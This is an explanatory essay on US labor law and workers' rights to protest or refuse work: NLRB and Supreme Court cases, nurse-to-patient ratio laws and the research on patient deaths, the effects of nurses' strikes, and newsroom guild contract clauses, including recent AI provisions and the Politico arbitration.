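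A more recent case involved a Home Depot employee in Minnesota who wrote "BLM" (Black Lives Matter) on his work apron and refused to remove it. In 2024 the Board ruled that the law protected him because he and his colleagues had earlier complained about racism in the store. A federal appeals court set that decision aside in November 2025, holding that the company had good enough reasons to keep the message off a uniform that customers see. Employees may therefore not be free to promote a cause on the job even if it is linked to their workplace.

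### Attacks on the employer's product

The U.S. Supreme Court case *National Labor Relations Board v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953) concerned ten technicians whom Jefferson Standard Broadcasting fired for criticising its product. The company, in Charlotte, North Carolina, had just opened the area's only television service. The technicians' union and the company disagreed over whether an arbitrator should be able to review dismissals in full. From 9 July 1949 the technicians picketed in their spare time with placards about the dispute, and the company kept paying them.

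On 24 August some of the technicians began handing out 5,000 leaflets headed "Is Charlotte a Second-Class City?" In them they complained that the station showed old films and had no equipment to cover local ball games, but did not mention the union or the dispute. The company dismissed ten technicians on 3 September. The Board ordered it to take back one man, who had no part in the leaflets, but let the other nine dismissals stand.

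The Supreme Court agreed with the Board. It called disloyalty the most basic reason for dismissing someone and found no visible connection between the leaflets and the labor dispute. The Board had accepted that the technicians did not deliberately misstate the facts and that their real aim, a better contract, was lawful. But the technicians had concealed that aim and presented themselves as experts speaking for the public. They would have had a better case if they had made their own interest in the dispute clear.

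Workers can lose legal protection even when they mention the dispute. Employees of a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minneapolis who wanted paid sick leave put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick workers. The Board ruled that the law protected them because the posters openly tied the health risk to the demand for sick leave. In 2017 a federal appeals court overruled the Board, mainly because the posters attacked the food's safety in a way likely to do the business lasting harm. Workers who warn the public about a dangerous product could lose protection for the same reason.

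### Complaints about the safety of patients and children

Nurses and carers often complain about danger to other people, and the NLRB's decisions depend heavily on how they connect that danger with their own work. The Board's *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004) is the hardest case for them. Boggs recounts in *Orchard Park Health Care Center* that a heat wave hit a New York nursing home that had no air conditioning and no bottled water for staff, and four residents went to hospital with dehydration. After some nurses discussed the heat, two of them called a state hotline for complaints about patient care. The home suspended one and fired the other.

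The two nurses testified that they had called only out of concern for the patients and not to change their own conditions. The administrative law judge still ruled in their favor, reasoning that a notice telling staff to report neglect was part of their working conditions. The NLRB agreed that they had acted together but held that the call was not for mutual aid or protection, so the Act did not cover it. The nurses would probably have had a stronger case if they had also complained about working in the heat themselves. (State whistleblower laws may protect a report like theirs where the NLRA doesn't.)

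The Board reached a similar result in a 2007 case about Massachusetts school bus drivers, who had written to the local school committee to oppose a new contractor, Five Star Transportation. Five Star won the contract and refused to hire them. The Board protected the drivers who had written about pay and working conditions, but not those who had written only about the children's safety.

By contrast, complaints about staffing usually win, because short staffing means more work for each employee as well as worse care. A judge ordered a hospital to reinstate an employee named Young, whom it had fired over a letter to a newspaper, according to Ogletree Deakins, another law firm for employers. The judge held that employees may publicly protest staffing shortages and other working conditions that affect patients. The Board upheld the order, and so did a federal appeals court in 2021. The NLRB's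 *Protected Concerted Activity* describes a similar case at Hispanics United of Buffalo, a social services provider that fired five employees for Facebook posts about workload and staffing.

The law can also protect formal objections to an unsafe assignment. In *Affinity Medical Center* (2015), the NLRB found that a hospital manager had unlawfully threatened to plaster "Assignment Despite Objection" forms on the forehead of any nurse who submitted one.

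These distinctions are hard to defend on public safety grounds. An employee who mentions her own workload may get more protection than one who mentions only the patients, though both report the same danger. But the NLRA is a labor law, and a Board that protected every complaint made in the public interest would go well beyond "mutual aid". Employees are better protected if they raise both working conditions and public safety, and can show that they discussed these concerns with coworkers.

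### Strikes over danger at work

A no-strike clause takes away the protection that the Baltimore machinists had, because Section 7 doesn't protect strikes that breach a contract. Even without an explicit clause, courts normally infer a promise not to strike over a dispute that the contract sends to binding arbitration. An ordinary no-strike clause doesn't cover strikes against serious unfair labor practices.

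Another exception is Section 502 of the 1947 amendments, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor* (2011). Under it, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace are not on strike, so a no-strike clause does not prevent them from leaving.

The Supreme Court interpreted Section 502 narrowly in *Gateway Coal Co. v. United Mine Workers* (1974). In April 1971 the airflow in a Pennsylvania coal mine dropped sharply, which can let explosive gas build up. The company discovered that three assistant foremen had recorded false airflow readings and suspended them. When it later let two of them return, the miners struck, saying they could not trust these men with their lives. The union refused to take the dispute to arbitration.

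The Court held that the contract's broad arbitration clause covered safety disputes and implied a promise not to strike over them. For Section 502 to apply, the union needed "ascertainable, objective evidence" that conditions were abnormally dangerous, not just an honest fear. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that miners should not have to wait underground for an arbitrator's decision. The majority noted that a union could accept arbitration and still keep the right to strike if the contract said so expressly. A union that wants to keep that right for safety disputes therefore needs to negotiate the exception in advance.

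Section 502 gives little protection to employees who fear for other people's safety. It refers to danger at the employees' own workplace, so a weapons engineer could hardly use it to protest what the weapon does abroad. A nurses' union must also give the hospital and the federal mediation service at least ten days' written notice of a strike, and nurses who strike during the notice period lose the Act's protection.

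### Refusals aimed at other companies

Section 8(b)(4) restricts secondary boycotts, in which a union puts pressure on one business to make it stop dealing with another. A union in dispute with a furniture factory may strike and picket there, but it may not call a strike at a shipping firm to make that firm refuse the factory's furniture. The ban also covers strikes to obtain a hot-cargo agreement, but it leaves ordinary primary strikes lawful.

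A union's purpose can make a refusal to work illegal, even if that purpose is only one of several. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Pipefitters* (1977), pipefitters refused to install heating and cooling units that came with the internal piping already fitted. Their contract with their employer, the subcontractor Hudik, reserved that piping work for them, but the general contractor, Austin, had specified the units. The Court upheld the National Labor Relations Board's finding that the union was partly trying to influence Austin, which made the refusal illegal. So a union's contract may not protect members who refuse work over a decision that another company controls.

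Unions have more freedom to appeal to the public. In a 1964 case about a boycott of Washington apples, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed union members to picket shops peacefully when they asked customers only not to buy the product of the employer in dispute. Section 8(b)(4) applies only to labor organisations and their agents, so it doesn't cover an employee who refuses work on her own. But the Act defines a labor organisation broadly enough to include an informal committee that deals with the employer over working conditions.

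### The two Soviet cargo cases

In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the president of the International Longshoremen's Association told its members to stop handling Soviet cargo. The union had no complaint about pay or conditions. Two of the resulting disputes reached the Supreme Court in 1982.

*International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* began in Boston, where union members refused to unload Russian wood for Allied, an American importer. Allied sued the union for damages. The union argued that Congress had aimed the boycott ban at labor disputes, not at political protests against a foreign government. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the refusal put pressure on the importer, the shipping line and the company that hired the dockworkers, none of which had a dispute with the union, and the Act has no exception for political motives. The Court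 also rejected a free-speech defense, because the union could express its views in other ways without harming these companies as the boycott did.

In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. International Longshoremen's Association*, union members in Florida refused to load an acid used in fertiliser onto ships bound for the Soviet Union, to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Their employer said this broke the no-strike clause and asked a federal court to order them back to work while an arbitrator decided whether it did. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 bars federal courts from issuing most injunctions in labor disputes, but since 1970 the Supreme Court had allowed an exception for strikes over issues that the parties had agreed to arbitrate. The exception did not apply here because no arbitrator could settle the dispute over Afghanistan, so the Court denied the injunction by six to three.

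The rulings are compatible because they concern different remedies. Under *Allied*, a union can be liable for a political boycott that harms neutral businesses. Under *Jacksonville*, an employer can't get a federal court to stop a politically motivated refusal merely by alleging that it breaks a no-strike clause, but it can ask an arbitrator to rule that the union broke the contract and then ask a court to enforce the decision. The NLRB can also seek an injunction against an illegal secondary boycott, because the 1932 Act doesn't restrict the Board. A union might therefore keep up a refusal for days or weeks before anyone orders it to stop, and then have to pay for the losses from its own funds.

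## How nurses made patient safety a working condition

Nurses' unions have got around many of these legal restrictions by bargaining over patient load, the number of patients one nurse looks after at a time. Patient load affects how quickly someone notices that a patient is getting worse, but it is also a working condition and therefore a mandatory subject of bargaining. This means a union can strike for a limit on it without claiming any right to make medical policy.

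### One more nurse on a 30-bed ward

A full 30-bed ward needs five nurses on each shift if each nurse has six patients, and six nurses if each has five patients. Over a 12-hour shift, the sixth nurse raises each patient's share of nursing time from 120 minutes to 144.

That nurse is expensive because the ward runs day and night, with two shifts a day, or 730 a year. A full-time nurse who works three 12-hour shifts a week covers about 145 of them after leave, so the hospital has to hire about five more people. If each costs $150,000 a year with benefits, this one ward costs roughly $750,000 more a year.

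If only five nurses turn up on a ward of 30 patients, a hospital with a limit of five patients per nurse must find a sixth nurse, empty five beds or break the rule. Patients who would have had those beds may wait in the emergency department instead. The contract also has to account for breaks. When two of six nurses go to lunch together, the other four have seven or eight patients each, unless the contract requires the hospital to send a replacement.

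### The California law

California nurses first sought staffing rules through their contracts. Nurses at San Francisco General Hospital negotiated staffing provisions in 1983, according to a history by the union SEIU 121RN, *California's groundbreaking nurse-to-patient ratios* (2020). But a contract covers only one employer, so a hospital that agrees to hire more nurses takes on costs that its competitors avoid. A state law applies the same staffing rules to every hospital, including those without a union.

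In 1999 the California Nurses Association sponsored such a law, Assembly Bill 394. The union argued that hospitals were cutting licensed nurses to save money under managed care, in which insurers hold down what they pay for treatment. The hospitals denied this. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that hundreds of nurses came to the Capitol to support the bill and that the state Senate passed it 21 to 17. One Senate opponent called the bill a reward for the union's campaign contributions to Democrats, according to California Healthline's *SACRAMENTO ROUND-UP*.

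An early version of the bill set specific ratios. Hospital lobbyists objected that staffing decisions were "too complex to be made by formula", and legislators amended the bill to let the state health department choose the numbers, according to California Healthline's *NURSE STAFFING*. Governor Gray Davis signed the amended bill. For medical and surgical wards, the department then heard proposals ranging from three patients per nurse to ten, the figure that hospital groups favored. It chose a limit of six from January 2004, falling to five a year later. Other limits include two patients per nurse in intensive care, four in pediatrics and six in psychiatry, according to California Healthline's *Study*. These ratios are minimum staffing levels, and hospitals must add nurses when patients are sicker.

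In November 2004 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration issued an emergency regulation that postponed the five-patient limit until 2008 and relaxed the rules for emergency departments. The administration cited a nursing shortage and hospitals' strained finances. The union sued, and its members picketed the governor's public appearances and fundraisers. In December he told an audience that the protesting nurses were "special interests". In March 2005 a state judge ruled that the administration had exceeded its authority, and the five-patient limit took effect. Nurses then joined teachers, firefighters and other public employees in a campaign against four measures the governor had put on the November ballot. Voters rejected all four, and he dropped his appeal over the ratios soon after.

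A court enforced the law in that dispute, but a union can seldom rely on a court when it challenges a hospital's own staffing policy. The nurses also had the money and members to keep the issue in the news for a year.

### Massachusetts, Oregon and the hospitals' objections

The Massachusetts Nurses Association tried to get similar limits through a ballot measure in 2018. Its proposal, Question 1, would have limited nurses on most medical and surgical wards to four patients each, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. It would also have barred hospitals from cutting other staff to pay for the nurses. The state's Health Policy Commission estimated the cost at $676 million to $949 million a year. The hospitals outspent the union and ran advertisements in which nurses opposed the measure. About 70% of voters rejected it.

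The hospitals' two main objections were cost and the inflexibility of fixed ratios. Two wards with 30 patients each can need very different amounts of care, and a ward's needs can change within hours. An experienced team can also handle more than a new one. A fixed ratio doesn't account for these differences, and a hospital that can't find another nurse at 3 a.m. may have to turn patients away. Adam Karlen, a nursing director at a Minnesota hospital, raised a similar objection when he compared a staffing bill there to "a massive dose of the wrong medicine".

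These are reasonable objections, but a flexible standard is much easier for a hospital to evade. If a rule requires only "adequate" staffing, the manager who has to pay for the extra nurse usually decides what is adequate.

Oregon's 2023 law is a compromise between the two. The state nurses' union and other health-care unions negotiated it with the hospital association, which had opposed earlier versions. It sets numerical limits for each type of unit, but a committee of nurses and managers at the hospital can approve a different arrangement. This gives nurses a say in when to make exceptions, although a committee with weak nurse members could approve too many. The state can fine hospitals that break the rules.

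### What the evidence on patient deaths shows

The best-known evidence for nurse-to-patient ratios was published in 2002, while California was setting its own. *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction*, by Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, used a survey of 10,184 nurses to measure patient loads at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals and compared these loads with the records of 232,342 surgical patients. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds that a patient would die within 30 days, after adjustment for how ill the patients were and for the hospitals' size, technology and teaching status. It was also associated with 23% higher odds of burnout among the nurses.

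Researchers estimated that about 2.3 more patients in every 1,000 would die if every hospital moved from four patients per nurse to six. At that rate, a ward that treats 2,000 surgical patients a year might prevent about two deaths annually by assigning each nurse five patients instead of six.

That estimate assumes that staffing caused the difference in deaths, which a comparison of hospitals at a single point in time can't establish. Hospitals that employ more nurses may also have better equipment and management, which would make nurses look more effective than they are. The bias can also go the other way, because hospitals assign more nurses to patients who are more likely to die. Almost all of the 35 studies in a 2014 review for England's health-guidance body had this cross-sectional design, according to *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, so their agreement is weaker evidence than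 one might expect from so many studies.

*Implications of the California nurse staffing mandate for other states* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010) applied a similar method to 2006 survey data from 22,336 nurses in California, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The researchers calculated that California's staffing levels would have meant 10.6% fewer surgical deaths in Pennsylvania and 13.9% fewer in New Jersey, or 468 lives, as HealthLeaders reported. Unions often quote these figures. But the study had no data from before the law, and Aiken cautioned that the mandate may not explain all of California's results, as even a union fact sheet notes (*Impact of Nurse-to-Patient Ratios*, Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO, 2011).

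*The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, working paper 2010, journal version 2012) used California's law to test whether ratios save lives. Some hospitals already met the new limit and others had to hire many nurses, so if they do, patients should have gained most at the hospitals that had to change most. The study measured "failure to rescue", the share of patients with a serious complication who died.

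| Patients per nurse in 2000–02 | Hospitals | Average patients per nurse, 2000–02 | Average patients per nurse, 2005–06 | Failure to rescue, 2000–02 | Failure to rescue, 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 6 | 53 | 7.06 | 4.71 | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43 | 4.27 | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57 | 3.90 | 16.8% | 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44 | 3.45 | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The law changed staffing. The hospitals with the heaviest patient loads per nurse cut them by a third, while those with the lightest made no change. Failure to rescue fell everywhere, but it fell less at the hospitals that had added the most nurses. When Cook and colleagues compared hospitals with one another in the same data, they also found the usual pattern of more deaths where loads were heavier. That pattern disappeared when they looked at changes within hospitals, which suggests that other differences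 between hospitals explain at least part of it.

This study seriously weakens the claim that California's law saved many lives, but it does not rule out a benefit. Cook and colleagues described their estimates as imprecise, and they could not test whether hospitals had dismissed aides and given their work to nurses. They suggested that extra nurses may help only alongside other improvements. *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation* compared California hospitals with hospitals in other states and found mixed results. Failure to rescue fell more at some California hospitals than elsewhere, but infections due to medical care rose more at some.

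The strongest evidence for a mandate comes from Queensland, Australia, which introduced minimum ratios at selected public hospitals in 2016. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 that had no mandate, before the change and two years later. The odds of death fell by 11% at the hospitals with ratios and did not change significantly at the others. Where nurses had one fewer patient each, the odds of death fell by 7%, about the same as the difference in Pennsylvania. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the added nurses.

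Comparing changes over time removes any fixed difference between the two groups of hospitals. It doesn't remove differences in trends that began before the law, and these are hard to check for with only one earlier measurement. Queensland did not choose the hospitals at random, only 36 of the 55 had reliable staffing figures, and the state health department helped pay for the research.

In *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service*, Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues (2022) followed wards at three English hospitals day by day rather than comparing one hospital with another. They found that patients were less likely to die when more of the hospital's own registered nurses were working, but found no such benefit from agency staff or support workers. Another factor could still explain the result, though only if it changed from day to day along with the staff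 rota.

More registered nurses therefore probably prevent some deaths, but it is less certain that a legal ratio always does. The benefit to nurses is easier to see, since each has fewer patients.

### How a contract punishes an understaffed shift

Under California's law, the health department could at first require a hospital that broke the limit to make a plan to correct the problem, but could not impose a fine, Cook and colleagues noted. The legislature added fines in 2019, of $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for later ones. A 2025 bill, *SB 596*, aimed in part to make clear that violations on separate days count separately, according to an analysis of the bill.

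In January 2023 more than 7,000 members of the New York State Nurses Association struck for three days at Montefiore Medical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York City. The City (2023) reported that they won raises of 19% over three years and what the union called "enforceable safe staffing ratios". Under the new contracts, the union can take a staffing complaint to an arbitrator, who can order the hospital to pay a penalty to the nurses who worked the understaffed shifts.

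That spring an arbitrator ordered Mount Sinai to pay about $127,000 to nurses in its neonatal intensive care unit, which had been short of staff on many shifts. Such payments give nurses a financial reason to record every understaffed shift.

An award may be too small to deter understaffing. Suppose the imaginary 30-bed ward is one nurse short for a 12-hour shift, and nurses earn $60 an hour. If the arbitrator orders the hospital to divide the missing nurse's wages among the other five, each gets $144 and the hospital pays $720, exactly what it saved by leaving the post empty. The hospital loses nothing by breaking the rule unless the award is larger than the wages or the publicity harms it. It may even gain, because nurses will not pursue every case. The payments also go to the nurses, not to patients who received worse care.

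### The New York strike of 2026

The 2023 contracts ran for three years, so the staffing limits were open to negotiation again at the end of 2025. Good Morning America (2026) reported the union's claim that the hospitals threatened to roll back the limits and cut the nurses' health benefits. About 15,000 nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai and a third system, NewYork-Presbyterian, went on strike on 12 January 2026.

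Montefiore and Mount Sinai settled after about four weeks. NYSNA's *Victory* puts keeping enforceable staffing standards first among the union's gains. The agreements also included raises of more than 12% over three years, more staff and protections against workplace violence, according to Fortune (2026). Between 86% and 96% of voting nurses at each hospital group approved the agreements, according to Our Town's *Nurses at Mount Sinai and Montefiore Ratify Pacts* (2026). Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected a similar proposal and stayed on strike.

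The last nurses on strike in New York City approved an improved offer on 21 February, with 93% in favor, according to Insurance Journal's *New York City’s Last Striking Nurses Approve New Contract* (2026). Their strike had lasted 41 days. The nurses at the other two systems already had much of what they won on staffing, and they gave up about a month's wages partly to keep it. Whenever a contract expires, the employer is likely to challenge a clause that costs it hundreds of thousands of dollars per ward.

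The new contracts also contain the union's first safeguards on artificial intelligence. Hospitals increasingly use software to flag patients at risk and to predict how many nurses a ward will need. Managers could undermine a staffing limit by following the prediction instead. A specific clause on AI also makes it harder for a hospital to use general management-rights wording to justify introducing these tools without bargaining, as Virginia Mason did with flu masks. The most useful safeguard for patients would probably be a nurse's right to overrule the software without punishment, which would help them more than a clause that only prevents layoffs.

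### What nurses' strikes cost patients

Congress worried about strikes when it decided whether hospital workers should have bargaining rights. It excluded nonprofit hospitals from the NLRA in 1947 and brought them back only in 1974, with extra conditions. The main one is that a union must give ten days' notice of a strike or picket, including the date and time. In most other industries, a union can strike without such notice.

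The hospital can use the ten days to postpone operations, move patients and hire temporary nurses. The notice also puts pressure on both sides to settle. In January 2023, several other New York hospitals reached agreements with NYSNA after it announced a strike date, and their nurses did not strike.

Nurses' strikes appear to kill some patients, even with notice. In *Do Strikes Kill?*, Gruber and Kleiner (2012) compared patients admitted during nurses' strikes in New York State over two decades with patients at the same hospital at other times and at other hospitals in the region. Deaths in hospital were 18.3% higher among patients admitted during a strike, and readmissions within 30 days were 5.7% higher. An earlier version with slightly higher estimates (Gruber and Kleiner 2010) estimated that 50 strikes caused 138 deaths among 38,228 patients.

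Gruber and Kleiner found little sign that deaths rose because hospitals admitted only the sickest people during strikes. The patients' age, income and illnesses were about the same as usual, and deaths did not start to rise before the strikes began. The harm was greatest for patients who needed the most nursing. Gruber and Kleiner counted only deaths in hospital within ten days of admission, so some of the patients who died might have lived only a little longer without a strike.

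Hiring temporary nurses did not prevent the rise in deaths. In 13 strikes for which news reports mentioned replacements, the hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual, and the death rate rose about as much as in the other strikes. This is hard to reconcile with hospital managers' assurances that care continues as normal.

Nurses' unions reply that the hospital has ten days to reduce admissions and is responsible for the patients it chooses to take. They also argue that understaffing harms patients every day, whereas a strike is temporary. Gruber and Kleiner themselves cautioned that unions may improve care in the long run, and cited research that found lower death rates from heart attacks at unionized hospitals.

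Rough arithmetic helps test the unions' second argument. The 138 deaths amount to 3.6 for every 1,000 patients admitted during a strike. The Pennsylvania estimate implies that giving each nurse one fewer patient prevents about 1.15 deaths per 1,000 patients. A strike that won this change would prevent as many deaths as it caused once the hospital had treated about three times as many patients as it admitted during the strike. After a strike of the median length, 19 days, that would take about two months. If the true benefit is a quarter as large, it would take about eight months, and if Cook and colleagues' finding of no benefit is right, the strike would never offset its deaths. The calculation applies only to strikes that improve staffing, and most of the 50 strikes in New York were over wages.

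## How newsroom guilds write editorial independence into contracts

Journalists have no numerical measure of honest reporting like the one nurses could use for patient safety, so their unions have negotiated limits on what an editor or owner can make a journalist do. The NewsGuild, formerly the Newspaper Guild, is the largest of these unions in the US. Most of the limits it has negotiated protect a journalist's name or job and benefit readers only indirectly.

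### The right to withhold a byline

The simplest clause lets journalists keep their names off their stories, though the stories still run and the journalists still get paid. The Associated Press quoted its version in a statement carried by Adweek's *AP Byline Protest*: "An employee's byline shall not be used over his/her protest."

A dispute at the Montreal Gazette tested how far this right goes. In December 2001 its owner, CanWest, began making the Gazette and its other big Canadian dailies run "national editorials" written at its Winnipeg headquarters. Many Gazette reporters thought this would silence local editorial boards and took their names off their stories for two days. Management told them to restore the bylines, arguing that the clause existed to protect a journalist's professional integrity, for example when an editor had altered a story, and that the reporters were using it together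 to fight a legitimate decision by the owner.

The arbitrator, Lussier (2003), sided with the union in *Sentence arbitrale*. The clause had no conditions attached, so he held that neither its heading, "Employee Integrity", nor its use by many reporters at once limited it. Columns and opinion pieces were an exception because the contract required them to carry a name. He declared that management had to respect the reporters' choice, but he did not rule on the national editorials, which the editor-in-chief said had more or less ended in mid-2002.

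Unions also use the clause to apply pressure in pay talks. In November 2018, Guild members at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette withheld more than 1,400 bylines in almost a month (Berg, 2021). When Washington Post reporters withheld theirs in 2002, the paper's chief negotiator conceded their right to do so (PBS, 2002). Byline strikes cost members no wages, and a no-strike clause probably doesn't prevent them, because the contract grants the right to withhold bylines. However, they do little damage beyond embarrassing the employer.

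Some employers have negotiated narrower wording. Law Insider's *Common use of Bylines Clause in Contracts* includes a version under which a protest "may be for journalistic reasons only". That would rule out a byline strike over pay, though the Montreal reporters might still have won under it. Another version in Law Insider covers only an "advance protest", which doesn't help a reporter who first sees the edited story in print.

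### A conscience clause for journalists

In 1973 the Guild asked the Pottstown Mercury for a right to refuse work that compromised an employee's integrity, but had to settle for less. Journalists at the Guardian's largely digital US newsroom, which unionised in 2015, later won that right in almost the same words. Under their 2020–24 contract, published by the News Media Guild (2023), management cannot make employees who protest perform "any practice which in the employee's judgment compromises the employee's integrity". It also cannot make employees distort facts or "create an impression which the employee knows to be false".

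The words "in the employee's judgment" make this clause unusually strong. The same contract lets employees refuse an assignment they "reasonably" believe is dangerous, and an arbitrator can check that belief against the facts. Under the integrity clause, an arbitrator would probably ask only whether the objection was sincere.

If an editor suspends a reporter for refusing to rewrite an advertiser's press release as news, the Guild could take the suspension to arbitration. The contract also requires "just and sufficient cause" for discipline, so the arbitrator could cancel the suspension and award the reporter lost pay.

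The reporter doesn't have to write the piece, but she can't keep it off the website, because the editor could give the press release to a colleague. The contract's grievance procedure excludes the company's right to assign work and its "control over editorial decisions and content", except where another clause limits them.

A union in another industry could use the Guardian clause as a model. It specifies what management can't require, relies on the employee's judgment and lets an outside arbitrator enforce it. The clause doesn't say what the objector will work on instead or whether refusing can affect later assignments or promotion, and a union should probably add both. These terms would matter more to engineers who spend a year on one project, such as the DeepMind staff who want a right to refuse, than they do to reporters who can start a new story the next day.

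Some integrity clauses also restrict the journalist. In the Law Insider version with the narrower byline right, an employee "shall not be required to and shall not" distort facts. An employer could cite those words to discipline a reporter for a misleading story.

### Advertisers, discipline and joint committees

The Newspaper Guild-CWA's *Ethics Code* (2006) goes further than most contracts. It calls for a "clear line between advertising and news" and a right to refuse any illegal or unethical task without reprisal. It also opposes disciplining anyone for exposing an attempt to suppress news. But the code is union policy, so it binds employers only if they agree to put its terms in a contract.

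Contracts often use broader wording to protect employees from advertisers. The Guardian can't require employees to use their position for anything except their job duties, which would probably bar it from ordering them to help sell advertising. An employee who refused an unethical order could also rely on the contract's discipline rules, which require the company to consider whether its policy was reasonable, its investigation fair and the penalty proportionate.

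Joint committees vary widely in their power. The Guardian's safety committee has equal numbers of union and management members, and the company can't unreasonably refuse a change that a majority agrees would significantly improve safety. The New York Times's technology workers struck for eight days and won a committee on artificial intelligence, but that committee's role is only "to discuss the potential impact" of the technology.

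| Clause | Who can invoke it | What an arbitrator could order | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byline | The journalist | Leave the name off | Run the story unsigned |
| Integrity | The journalist who objects | Cancel any discipline and restore lost pay | Give the work to someone else |
| Separation from advertising | The journalist, or the union if the clause binds the company directly | Stop giving journalists advertising work | Choose the stories and the advertisers |
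| Just cause for discipline | The employee, through the union | Reinstatement with back pay | Set reasonable rules and editorial policy |
| Joint committee | Usually the union | Hold the meeting or supply information | Reject the advice, unless the contract limits this |
| AI notice and human review | The union | Give notice, bargain and have people edit the output | Use AI that meets the conditions |

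### New clauses for artificial intelligence

The older clauses were written for stories produced by a journalist, who can object to how the company uses them. When software writes a news summary, there is no journalist to withhold a byline. Newer contracts therefore place duties on the company that the union can enforce without waiting for an individual to protest.

More than three dozen newsroom contracts now cover AI, according to the NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. New Republic journalists may use generative AI as a "complementary tool" but not as the main means of creating editorial work, and the company can't use it to justify layoffs or lower pay. Ziff Davis, a digital publisher, must label AI-generated content in publications that carry its journalists' bylines, the NewsGuild adds. People with editing responsibilities must also direct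 and review that content, but the contract sets no specific limits on which editorial tasks AI may do, Nieman Lab reported.

Labels and human review help readers more directly than a byline clause does, because labels show how the company produced an article and reviewers may catch errors before publication.

### The Politico arbitration

Politico's journalists negotiated for 20 months before reaching their first contract in 2024, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*. The contract requires Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would materially change journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI that Politico uses in newsgathering must meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

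Starting in August 2024, the union filed grievances over two products. One, Live Summaries, posted AI-written coverage of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, let paying subscribers generate 500-word policy reports that cited Politico journalists' work. Wired, as cited in Boston DSA's *AI in Court*, described AI output that used the phrase "criminal migrants" and did not reflect that the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

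Politico argued that the journalists' contract did not cover the tools because its technology and business staff had developed them. If the arbitrator had accepted this, a company could have avoided its AI clause by moving the work to another department.

On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled for the union. He found that Politico had not given the notice or the chance to bargain that the contract required, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). No editor had reviewed the summaries or the reports. Politico had left errors in the summaries uncorrected, and some summaries broke its style rules. The arbitrator wrote that if accuracy is the baseline, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

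The parties then negotiated a remedy for several months. In 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The union won more than the contract guaranteed. The contract doesn't ban AI, and Politico could have kept such tools if it had given notice, bargained and had people check the output.

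The wording helped the union a great deal because it tied AI to Politico's own standards. The arbitrator could compare the output with the company's stylebook and didn't have to decide for himself what good journalism is. But the ruling came 15 months after the first grievances and long after the convention and debate, too late to help readers who had relied on the faulty summaries.

### The publishers' case for final control

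Publishers argue that the people who answer for a newspaper must have the final say over what it prints. The company usually pays if someone wins a libel suit, and it loses money if readers leave. In the US it also has a First Amendment right to choose its content. CanWest's lawyer argued in Montreal that people may disagree with an owner's opinions, but that it is normal for an owner to want to express them.

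US courts mostly accept that argument. In 1937 the Associated Press told the Supreme Court that press freedom exempted it from the NLRA. It lost five to four, but the Court said the AP could still dismiss editorial employees who didn't follow its editorial policies.

A union that makes editorial independence its main public demand may expose its members to dismissal, as a later case at the Santa Barbara News-Press shows. In 2006 the paper's journalists accused its owner of interfering with the news and demanded a clear separation between reporting and the opinion and business sides. They voted for a union, and the paper fired eight reporters. The NLRB ordered the paper to take them back, but in *Ampersand Publishing v. NLRB* (2012) the D.C. Circuit set the order aside, holding that the campaign was mainly an attempt to control the paper's content, which the law does not protect.

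The guilds reply that an owner's decisions also affect journalists' reputations and their ability to do their work. The Montreal reporters pointed out that the first national editorial called for lower capital-gains taxes for private foundations, and that the family behind CanWest had such a foundation. Readers might reasonably suspect the whole paper of serving the family's interests. For similar reasons, Amos Laor, a lawyer for the Politico journalists' union, described ethical standards as part of journalists' labor rights.

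This is a good argument for byline and refusal clauses, since the owner can still publish the story without the objector's help. It is a weaker argument for letting a union decide what to publish, because readers didn't choose the union either.

### What the clauses could not stop

The sports website Deadspin had a union and a popular staff when a private equity firm bought its parent company in 2019. That October, management told the writers to cover only sports and related subjects, though the site was known for its writing on politics and culture. It fired the acting editor, Barry Petchesky, the next day. About 20 writers and editors resigned within days. Many of them founded Defector, a site owned by its staff. The company kept Deadspin's name and archive.

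Opinion pages are even harder for a union to protect, because they have traditionally expressed the owner's views. In October 2024 the owners of the Washington Post and the Los Angeles Times, Jeff Bezos and Patrick Soon-Shiong, each stopped a planned endorsement of Kamala Harris for president. Three members of the Los Angeles Times editorial board resigned. In February 2025 Bezos announced that the Post's opinion pages would support "personal liberties and free markets" and would not publish opposing views on those subjects, and the opinion editor left. An integrity clause might have protected a writer who refused to draft an editorial supporting those positions, but it couldn't have forced either owner to publish an endorsement.

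The Post's union contract did protect a columnist's job. The paper fired Karen Attiah in September 2025 for social media posts about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, accusing her of "gross misconduct". In August 2026 an arbitrator found that the paper had not shown good cause for firing her and ordered it to reinstate her with back pay, Fortune (2026) reported. The order did not change Bezos's control of the opinion pages.

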